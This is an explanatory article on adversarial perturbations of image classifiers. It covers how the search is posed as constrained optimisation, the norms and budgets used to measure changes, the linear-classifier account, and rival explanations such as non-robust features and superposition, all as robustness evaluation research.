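# Adversarial perturbation as constrained optimisation: how small a change can fool a classifier, and how to measure it

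## The problem: change the output, keep the change small

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer, although the input seems much the same to a person. Most of the research concerns images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image networks misclassify pictures with changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", a name still in use. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report an extreme case in which changing the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one brightness step out of 255, was enough to make the image network Inception v3 misclassify a picture.

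Few small changes to an input alter a classifier's output, so random trials are a poor way to find one. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for that network, averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), made it misclassify every digit. Random noise about five times as large made it misclassify 5% of them. Computing the adversarial perturbations means solving an optimisation problem with constraints.

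### What the search works with

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one of several classes. In a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of a pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so each 299 × 299 input to Inception v3 is a list of 268,203 numbers.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for every class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score, written C(x). The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. When a change to the input reduces the margin to zero, two classes tie for the highest score. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary.

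A loss is a single number that grows as the classifier does worse on an input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. It is 0.42 for the scores above if the first class is correct, and it rises without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of n numbers, one for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, whereas a search for perturbations keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to choose how to change the pixels. Computing the input gradient requires access to the model's internals, which people who test their own models have.

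The perturbation itself is δ, another list of n numbers, and the altered input is x + δ. Its size depends on which norm measures it. Here are the four common norms, applied to two perturbations of an input with only four values:

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | δ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values change | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 0.8 |
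| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first perturbation is smaller under L0 and L1 but larger under L2 and L∞. (L0 is called a norm only by convention, since doubling every change doesn't double the count.) So "the smallest change" is defined only relative to a norm.

A search is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, and targeted if it must reach one wrong class t chosen beforehand. Targeted searches are generally harder. Carlini and Wagner point out that running a targeted search for every wrong class and keeping the success with the smallest change gives an untargeted result. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. For example, whoever runs a malware detector worries mainly about malicious programs passing as harmless.

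### Why people look for these changes in their own models

The obvious reason to study adversarial perturbations is security, since spam filters, malware detectors and ad-blockers have real opponents who gain when the classifier errs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a second reason, which applies even without an opponent. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a tester who tries a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. Searching for failures deliberately can reveal the difference. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) makes the same point with a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth knowing even if nobody believes that an attacker would try to crash it. The 2019 paper adds a third reason, which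 is to measure progress. On some tasks where a classifier beats people on ordinary inputs, small perturbations can reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing.

Developers can also mix the altered inputs into the training data, a method called adversarial training, to make the next version of the model harder to fool. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe a software library they built for adversarial training and benchmarking. They argue for shared code because high accuracy under attack may come from a robust model or from a weak attack, and one cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

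### Two demands that pull apart

A perturbation has to change the output and escape notice. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, since an unchanged picture escapes notice and swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog changes the label. But the swap doesn't reveal a failure of the classifier, because the new label is correct. Carlini and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that small changes leave the input's true class as it was, which is why researchers restrict themselves to them.

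The standard way to combine the demands is to cap the size of δ at a perturbation budget, ε. Papernot and colleagues note that, for one simple search method, a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to see. Misclassification becomes more likely because every perturbation of size at most 0.1 is also of size at most 0.2, so the most damaging perturbation under the larger budget is at least as damaging as the one under the smaller budget.

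That argument concerns the best possible perturbation, though, which an actual search may not find. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), the accuracy of Inception v3 under a quick one-step search stayed roughly level until ε reached 32 (on the 0–255 pixel scale), then fell slowly to almost zero at 128. A search with many small steps did better at smaller ε but stopped improving at around 48. The remaining experiments used ε of 16 or below, where a person would see the change as slight noise, if they noticed it at all.

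If the budget ε is too large, people can see the change. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) tested two classifiers with certified defences, raising ε until an ordinary search fooled the first on 86.0% of images and the second on 83.5%. When people were shown an altered and an unaltered image, they picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. At still larger budgets, it can be unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake at all. *Defense-GAN* (2018), for example, includes altered images whose class is hard to make out by eye.

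### Three ways to write the problem down

With two demands, a researcher can put either one in the constraint and optimise the other, or can add them together. All three versions are in use. The first looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen norm, C(x + δ) is the class the classifier returns for the altered input, and y is the correct class. For a targeted search, C(x + δ) = t replaces the first condition. The second condition requires each of the n values of the altered input to lie between 0 and 1.

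Szegedy and colleagues wrote the targeted version of the problem this way in 2013, using the L2 norm. The task is to minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ, where f is the classifier, x the original image, r the perturbation and l the target class. In other words, they wanted the valid image closest to x that the network labels l. They noted that several images may be equally close, and that the problem is trivial if the network already labels x as l, because then r = 0 solves it. They considered the exact computation hard in general, so they used an approximation.

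The box constraint, x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ, keeps every pixel of x + δ within the valid brightness range, whether or not anyone would notice the change. A pixel at 0.98 can go down by 0.1 but up by only 0.02, so a perturbation that would otherwise fool the classifier may be invalid for a very bright or very dark picture, and the smallest valid change can be larger than the smallest change without the box. The constraint also allows values that an ordinary image file can't store, since these files hold whole-number brightness levels from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner therefore solve the problem with continuous values, round to the nearest level, and repair the result if it no longer fools the classifier. Their perturbations are small enough for rounding to undo, but they note that rounding rarely matters when the changes are a tenth of the brightness range.

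The second form fixes the size and looks for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

L(x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered input when y is the correct class, and ε is the perturbation budget. A targeted search instead minimises the loss for class t. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states the problem more generally, as maximising the loss over a set of allowed perturbations, which can be defined by an L∞ budget or in other ways. Some papers, such as *AttackBench* (2024), instead minimise a loss with the opposite sign, which decreases as the classifier gets worse.

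The third form turns the demand for a changed label into a price:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

In Carlini and Wagner's version, f stands for a new function instead of the classifier. This function is zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the wanted wrong answer. The simplest untargeted choice is the margin of the correct class, with negative values set to zero. The positive number c sets the weight of a unit of remaining margin relative to a unit of size of the change. This form does not force the label to change, and if c is too small, the objective is minimised by leaving the input as it is.

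In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also used a weighted sum to get approximate answers, but they applied the weight c to the perturbation's size, minimising c|r| plus the loss for the target class. A large c therefore favours a small perturbation in their paper, but favours misclassification in Carlini and Wagner's. Szegedy and colleagues specify the *smallest* c that still yields the target class, which looks like a slip, because when c weights the size, the largest such c gives the smallest perturbation.

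The names for the three forms vary as much as the notation. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, call them the minimum norm attack, the maximum loss attack and the regularization-based attack. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, call the first "zero-confidence" and the second "fix-perturbation". They also use "margin" for the distance from x to the decision boundary, whereas most of the formulas above use a difference of scores.

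### How the forms relate

For a correctly classified input, let d be the size of the smallest valid perturbation that changes its label, counting a tie on the decision boundary as a change. A perfect search within a fixed budget ε succeeds exactly when ε ≥ d, because the budget then includes that smallest perturbation, while any smaller budget includes none that change the label. If d = 0.05, for example, the search fails with a budget of 0.04 and succeeds with 0.05 or 0.08.

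Even a perfect search can miss a perturbation that changes the label if it maximises cross-entropy, because with more than two classes the input with the highest cross-entropy is not always misclassified. Suppose one allowed perturbation leaves the correct class with probability 0.40 and two rivals with 0.30 each, while another leaves the correct class with 0.45 and a single rival with 0.55. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second changes the label, so the search would return the first and report failure. Using the negative of the margin as the loss removes the problem.

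Someone with a perfect fixed-budget search could find d by trying budgets until they had the smallest one that works. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) builds a practical method on this idea by adjusting ε during the search. Conversely, someone who knew d for every test input would know the result at any budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified, as the share whose d is greater than ε.

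Real searches can miss changes that would fool the classifier. If a search succeeds at budget ε, then d is at most ε, but if it fails, d could still be smaller than ε. Similarly, as Scionis and colleagues stress, the distance returned by a search for the smallest change is only an upper bound on d, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

The search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where the classifier scores two classes equally, while a fixed-budget search continues past the boundary as far as the budget allows and returns a confident error. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) favours the fixed-budget search for an attacker, because a defender can undo an input that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. But d is more informative for measuring how far a model's correct answers extend.

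It is also the harder one to get. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by where the awkward part of the problem sits. Under L2 or L∞ the set of perturbations within a budget is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, so a search can easily keep to it. The loss is the part with bumps and hollows. Looking for the smallest change swaps these around: the size is easy to minimise, but the set of perturbations that change the label can have almost any shape, and the search has to land in it. (The tidy half of this picture fails for L0. Halfway between two perturbations that each alter one pixel lies one that alters two.)

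The weighted sum has the weakest link to the other two forms. Carlini and Wagner claim that for some c its best solution matches that of the smallest-change problem, and Alam and colleagues claim that all three forms have identical solutions for suitably chosen constants. Neither paper proves its claim, and neither claim can hold for every classifier. For an input with a single value and no box constraint, suppose the margin is 1 − δ, so that the label changes at δ = 1. Up to that point the weighted sum is δ + c(1 − δ), which is smallest at δ = 0 if c is below 1 and at δ = 1, the right answer, if c is above 1. If the margin instead flattens out near the boundary, as (1 − δ)², the weighted sum is smallest at δ = 1 − 1/(2c), which is 0.9 for c = 5 and 0.99 for c = 50 but does not reach 1 for any finite c.

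The weighted sum also only partly matches the fixed-budget form. With the straight-line margin, a budget of 0.5 gives δ = 0.5, but the weighted sum's solution jumps from δ = 0 to δ = 1 as c passes 1, so no value of c singles out a δ in between. The weighted sum can still be useful. Szegedy and colleagues noted that theirs would be exact if the loss were convex, but is an approximation for neural networks.

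Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, write down a version that combines the first two forms:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The searcher wants the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, subject to a self-imposed budget. Let d be the size of that change and ε the budget. (In their notation, ε is the perturbation and φ is the budget.) The budget doesn't affect which change is smallest. It only rules that change out when d is greater than ε, in which case the problem has no solution.

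Researchers use the word "budget" both for a limit on the perturbation δ and for a rule that stops the search, and a budget can be one without being the other. The limit ε rules out any larger δ, however well it works, but a search that hits this limit can continue after projection moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. In the method of *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which alters two pixels per round, the cap on altered pixels also fixes the number of rounds. A cap of 10% on a 784-pixel image allows 78 pixels and so 39 rounds, after which the program halts whether or not the label has changed. If it halts without success, some other choice of 78 pixels might still have worked. A query budget, which caps the number of passes through the model, only stops the search and doesn't rule out any δ.

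## Why a small change can be enough: the linear case

Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a neural network's answer is hard, but for a linear classifier it takes a single division. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The linear classifier outputs "yes" when the score s is above 0 and "no" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where s = 0. For an input classified as "yes", s is also the margin.

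### The smallest flip

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input is. To turn a "yes" into a "no" it has to lower the score by at least s. How far a perturbation of size ε can lower the score depends on the norm:

- Under L∞, every value may move by up to ε. Moving the i-th value against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. Moving all of them this way lowers it by ε times the L1 norm of w.
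- Under L2, the best δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w, and the score falls by ε times the L2 norm of w.
- Under L1, the changes share a total of ε. Each unit of change to the i-th value lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. The score falls by ε times the L∞ norm of w.

The norm of w that appears in each case is the dual of the norm that measures δ. In general, the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. The smallest perturbation that flips the answer therefore has size

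d = s / ‖w‖*

No smaller perturbation works, because |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖* ‖δ‖ (Hölder's inequality). *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the L2 solution as δ = −s·w/‖w‖₂², the perpendicular from x to the boundary, and also gives formulas for other norms.

In a linear classifier with more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the current class. The distance to that boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. The class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the nearest boundary. Under L2, the boundary with a rival that is 1 point behind is 0.5 away if the weight difference has length 2, while the boundary with a rival that is 3 points behind is only 0.3 away if the weight difference has length 10.

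The formula ignores the box constraint, which can make the smallest valid flip larger.

### A classifier with four features

The worked numbers in later sections use a classifier with weights w = (4, −3, 2, 1) and b = −2.2, and the input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The score is 2.4 − 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 2.2 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes". These are the smallest flips:

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Smallest flip | δ |
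|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1: 10 | 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05) |
| L2 | L2: √30 ≈ 5.48 | 0.091 | (−0.067, 0.05, −0.033, −0.017) |
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 0.125 | (−0.125, 0, 0, 0) |

Each δ lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, where the classifier outputs "no". All three altered inputs stay inside the box, so the formula is exact here.

The L1 flip changes only one feature, but it moves that feature two and a half times as far as the L∞ flip moves any feature. L0 has no dual norm, though the smallest L0 change in this example is easy to find by hand. Changing any single feature can flip the classifier, although the fourth has to go all the way from 0.5 to 0.

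### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the L∞ case to argue that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. They start from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that. But suppose that every one of n values changes by ε in the direction that its weight favours. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, their L1 norm is mn, and the score moves by

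εmn

For the four-feature classifier, m is 2.5, so ε = 0.05 changes the score by 0.05 × 2.5 × 4 = 0.5, which is the whole margin. With more inputs, the largest change to any one input is still ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n as long as m stays the same.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each value moves by ε with a random sign, the effect on the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε times the L2 norm of w. When all the weights have the same magnitude m, this standard deviation is εm√n, so the aligned change is √n times stronger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, which makes the aligned change about 388 times stronger. If ε and m are both 0.01, the aligned change moves the score by about 15 and a random one typically moves it by about 0.04.

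The advantage is smaller when the weights are unequal. For the four-feature classifier it is 10/5.48, or about 1.8, compared with 2 for equal weights. Of the 16 ways to choose the signs of four changes of 0.05, only one changes the classification.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network. One of their digit classifiers, when unprotected, misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

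Very close to a given input, a neural network's loss changes roughly as a linear function would, with the input gradient in place of the weights w. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore proposes the fast gradient sign method, which adds ε times the sign of each gradient entry to the matching entry of the input. The paper demonstrates the method on a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With ε = 0.007, the label becomes "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the change is too small to see. This ε corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the pixel values. GoogLeNet labels the pattern of signs by itself "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the "gibbon" label depends on the photograph as well as the pattern.

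### Aligned and random changes on real classifiers

The small digit network that Szegedy and colleagues fooled was one of several classifiers they tested on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images. Their measure of distortion, the root mean square change per pixel, is

√( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

where x′ is the altered image and n = 784. This is the L2 length of the perturbation divided by 28. The table gives the average distortion that brought each classifier's accuracy on its training images down to 0%. (Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.)

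| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| 400-unit autoencoder with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear classifier with weak weight decay needed about as much distortion as the networks with hidden layers, so depth can't explain why these models are fragile. Stronger weight decay increased the distortion needed but reduced accuracy. Shrinking w and b by the same factor can't alone explain the increase, since halving both also halves s and ‖w‖* and leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged.

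Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the typical adversarial distortion, left 51% of the digits correctly classified, although a person could hardly read them. Szegedy and colleagues don't say which classifier this was. This accuracy is lower than the simplest linear picture suggests. A distortion of 0.06 corresponds to an L2 length of about 1.7, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes an image that far towards a given flat boundary only about 5% of the time. More errors are to be expected, however, because ten classes mean up to nine boundaries and many images lie closer to a boundary than the average image does.

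*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that to change a linear classifier's label for an n-dimensional input, noise in a random direction typically has to be about √n times as long, under L2, as the smallest adversarial perturbation. It also proves that within a random k-dimensional subspace, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is about √(n/k) times as long as the smallest one overall. Both results also hold for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are flat enough.

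They then measured the ratio on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. Even with k at a hundredth of n, where the formula predicts a factor of 10, the measured averages were only 4% to 10% above the prediction. So near ordinary images, the boundaries of these deep networks behave much like flat ones. A perturbation also doesn't have to be precisely aimed, because the smallest change that fools the network within a random 1% of the available dimensions is only about ten times as long as the smallest one overall.

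### What the linear account explains

If the direction of a perturbation is what matters, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that they do. Misclassified inputs formed continuous stretches along the line given by the signs of the gradient. This counts against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be scattered through the input space like rational numbers among the reals.

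The linear account also suggests why a perturbation computed for one model often fools another. Models trained on the same task may learn similar weights, so that a δ aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with the other's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified one, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers accept that linearity doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

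There are also proofs for networks with random, untrained weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step, roughly 1/√n the length of the input, is enough to change the sign of such a network's output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this kind of result to networks with more layers. The weakness can therefore exist before training, although training could change it.

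### Where it falls short

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out a gap in the εmn argument. A larger n increases the effect of the perturbation, but it can increase the score w·x just as much, and then the ε needed to change the classification stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version, with an error rate of 2.7% in both cases. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so having over fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

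The effect of dimension therefore depends on how w·x grows. In the enlarged digits, the weights match the shape of the digits, so the pixels' contributions keep adding up. If the weights have little to do with the image, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, w·x grows only as √n, and the L∞ change needed for a flip shrinks as 1/√n. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the condition for a small change to cause a flip: |w·x| must be much smaller than ‖w‖. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with random noise, because adversarial and random changes act on the same score.

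The value of m also changes as n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as √n. Under the εmn argument with a constant m, it would grow as n.

Tanay and Griffin also give an example in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier gives no weight to the left half and about the same weight to every pixel on the right. Flipping its prediction with equal changes to those pixels requires shifting each by 0.5, which turns the right half grey, so a person would no longer be sure of the class either.

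"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" argues that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. Suppose the first of two features is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second is always 0. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, 10) classify this data identically, but the input (1, 0) is at an L2 distance of 1 from the first boundary and only about 0.1 from the second. Training on accuracy alone does not favour the first weights, because the second feature never varies in the data. In the paper's experiments, weak regularisation let the boundary tilt and produced strong adversarial examples, while strong regularisation prevented the worst of them.

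Searching for adversarial perturbations also shows that deep networks are not fully linear. For a linear classifier under an L∞ budget, one step along the signs of the gradient is the most damaging perturbation, so taking many smaller steps could not improve on it. Smaller steps do find more damaging perturbations on deep networks, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts this against linearity as a full explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed another sign of curvature. On some datasets, the one-step method failed on part of the images even with a very large ε, whereas a big enough step would always flip a linear classifier if the box constraint allowed it.

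*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. For a simple synthetic dataset, they prove a bound that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. The bound implies that in high dimensions, even a classifier with a very low error rate has an error close to most inputs. Whether real images behave like the synthetic data is an open question.

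### Predictive features that people do not use

In the tilting explanation, adversarial examples arise from directions that carry no information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue for the main rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they attribute adversarial examples to patterns in images that people don't notice but that do predict the class. They define a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can wipe out or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy does not penalise a network for using useful but non-robust features, and an adversarial perturbation works by altering them.

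In their main experiment, they take an image, say of a dog, and add a small perturbation that makes a trained network classify it as a cat. They relabel the image "cat", do the same throughout the training set, and train a new network on the result. To a person, almost every label in the new set looks wrong. If perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful about ordinary images.

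On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It still reached 43.7% in a harder version, where every image of one class got the same wrong label, so relying on visible features would lead to wrong answers on the test.

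This is consistent with the arithmetic of the linear case. Once the weights are known, the dual norm gives the size of the change needed to flip the label, and Ilyas and colleagues try to explain why training produces weights that make that change so small. They don't claim to explain every adversarial example, and they cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that can't teach a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights.

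Later work suggests that the rival explanation is less complete than it seemed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary supervised training kept 64.5% of the original accuracy, while a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

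They also re-examined a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features seemed to produce a robust classifier. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of searches, the classifier showed limited robustness. This doesn't affect the relabelling experiment, because that experiment measures accuracy on ordinary images.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features, though they look unfamiliar, respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

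In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. They suggest it could be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small artificial models, they could change robustness by changing superposition, and superposition by changing robustness. In the image network ResNet18, they tested only whether adversarial training affects superposition, and found that it does.

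*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with Ilyas and colleagues' account. It proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they are harmful under attack and interfere with other features, and that features overlap less because there are fewer of them.

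## Choosing a distance and setting the budget

A tester has to choose a norm before searching for a perturbation, and a fixed-budget search also needs a value for ε. The norm and ε define which changes count as small, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### What each norm allows

For an input with two values and a budget of ε = 0.1, the perturbations allowed under L∞ form a square with corners such as (0.1, 0.1). Under L2 they form a disc, and under L1 they form a diamond with corners such as (0.1, 0). In higher dimensions, a perturbation at any corner of the L∞ shape still changes every value by ε, while a perturbation at any corner of the L1 shape changes only one value.

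The most damaging perturbation depends on the shape. As the smallest flips of the four-feature classifier showed, it tends to change every value by the same amount under L∞, each value in proportion to its weight (or, in a neural network, to the input gradient) under L2, and a single value under L1.

In a photograph, an L∞ perturbation tends to look like faint noise across the whole picture, even in plain areas such as sky. An L2 perturbation is uneven, with larger changes where they affect the loss strongly and almost none elsewhere. An L1 search tends to produce a few strong dots, often coloured, because a colour pixel has three values and one can change without the other two. L0 limits only how many values change, so each chosen value can go anywhere between 0 and 1.

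The box constraint spreads L1 perturbations out a little, because no value can change by more than 1. Using a full L1 budget of 12 therefore means changing at least 12 values, and more if some of them start in the middle of the brightness range.

All four norms compare images position by position, so a harmless change can have a very large norm. Suppose an image has black and white stripes one pixel wide. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, the largest change possible under any of the norms, although a person would see the same stripes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public ranking of robust models. It calls resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and cites research on other changes, such as shifts in position or colour.

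Robustness under one norm is also weak evidence of robustness under others. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model resistant to changes spread across the input may be substantially weaker against sparse ones.

### How concentrated L1 perturbations have to be

An L1 budget limits the total change but leaves it to the search how to distribute it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the strong dots are necessary by also capping the change to each value. With an L1 budget B and a cap c, the allowed perturbations satisfy

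‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Capping the change to each feature may add little to the total budget, as the four-feature classifier shows. Its smallest L1 flip is 0.125, all on the first feature, which has a weight of 4. If no feature may change by more than 0.075, changing the first feature by that amount lowers the score by 0.3, and the second, with a weight of −3, has to rise by 0.067 to lower it by the remaining 0.2. The total is then about 0.142, so a cap 40% below the original change needs only 13% more budget. A cap of 0.05 raises the total to 0.2, because all four features then have to change by the full amount.

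Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 search methods on six networks without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For each of the 18 combinations of method and network, they lowered the cap in steps from 1 to 2/255 and recorded the lowest cap at which the search kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. This cap was 32/255 or lower in every combination, and 2/255 in two of them. At these caps, the searches kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%.

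The perturbations also covered more of the image. Their effective support, (‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂)², rose by a median of 177%. This measure equals k when k values change by the same amount.

A capped perturbation could look less concentrated because it is smaller overall. To check, the researchers reran the uncapped search on the same images, limiting its L1 budget to what the capped perturbation had used. For one method on CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it, so the difference didn't come from total size.

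The cap has to apply during the search. When the researchers clipped perturbations to 16/255 after the search, two methods succeeded on only 46.7% and 3.8% of images, 45 and 88 percentage points lower than when they searched under the cap. Clipping afterwards removes part of the change when the search can no longer compensate elsewhere.

Some of the retained success reflects weak uncapped searches. On one ImageNet network, a method succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only removes options, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. Comparing against such a baseline makes the capped search look better than it is.

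Results for adversarially trained networks varied more. For a network trained against L∞ perturbations, one method lost more than 5% of its success at every cap tested, even 64/255, possibly because the network had already learned to resist small changes everywhere and was mainly vulnerable to strong local ones. On ordinary networks, the dots seem to be largely an artefact of the search method. The main experiments used L1 budgets of 4 for the two CIFAR datasets, a third of the usual value, and 20 for ImageNet, half the usual value, so the caps may not carry over to standard evaluations.

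### The customary budgets

Most evaluations use the same few values of ε, which lets readers compare models from different papers. Scionis and colleagues give these as the reference values for AutoAttack:

| Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

AutoAttack doesn't cover L0, and there is no established benchmark for it.

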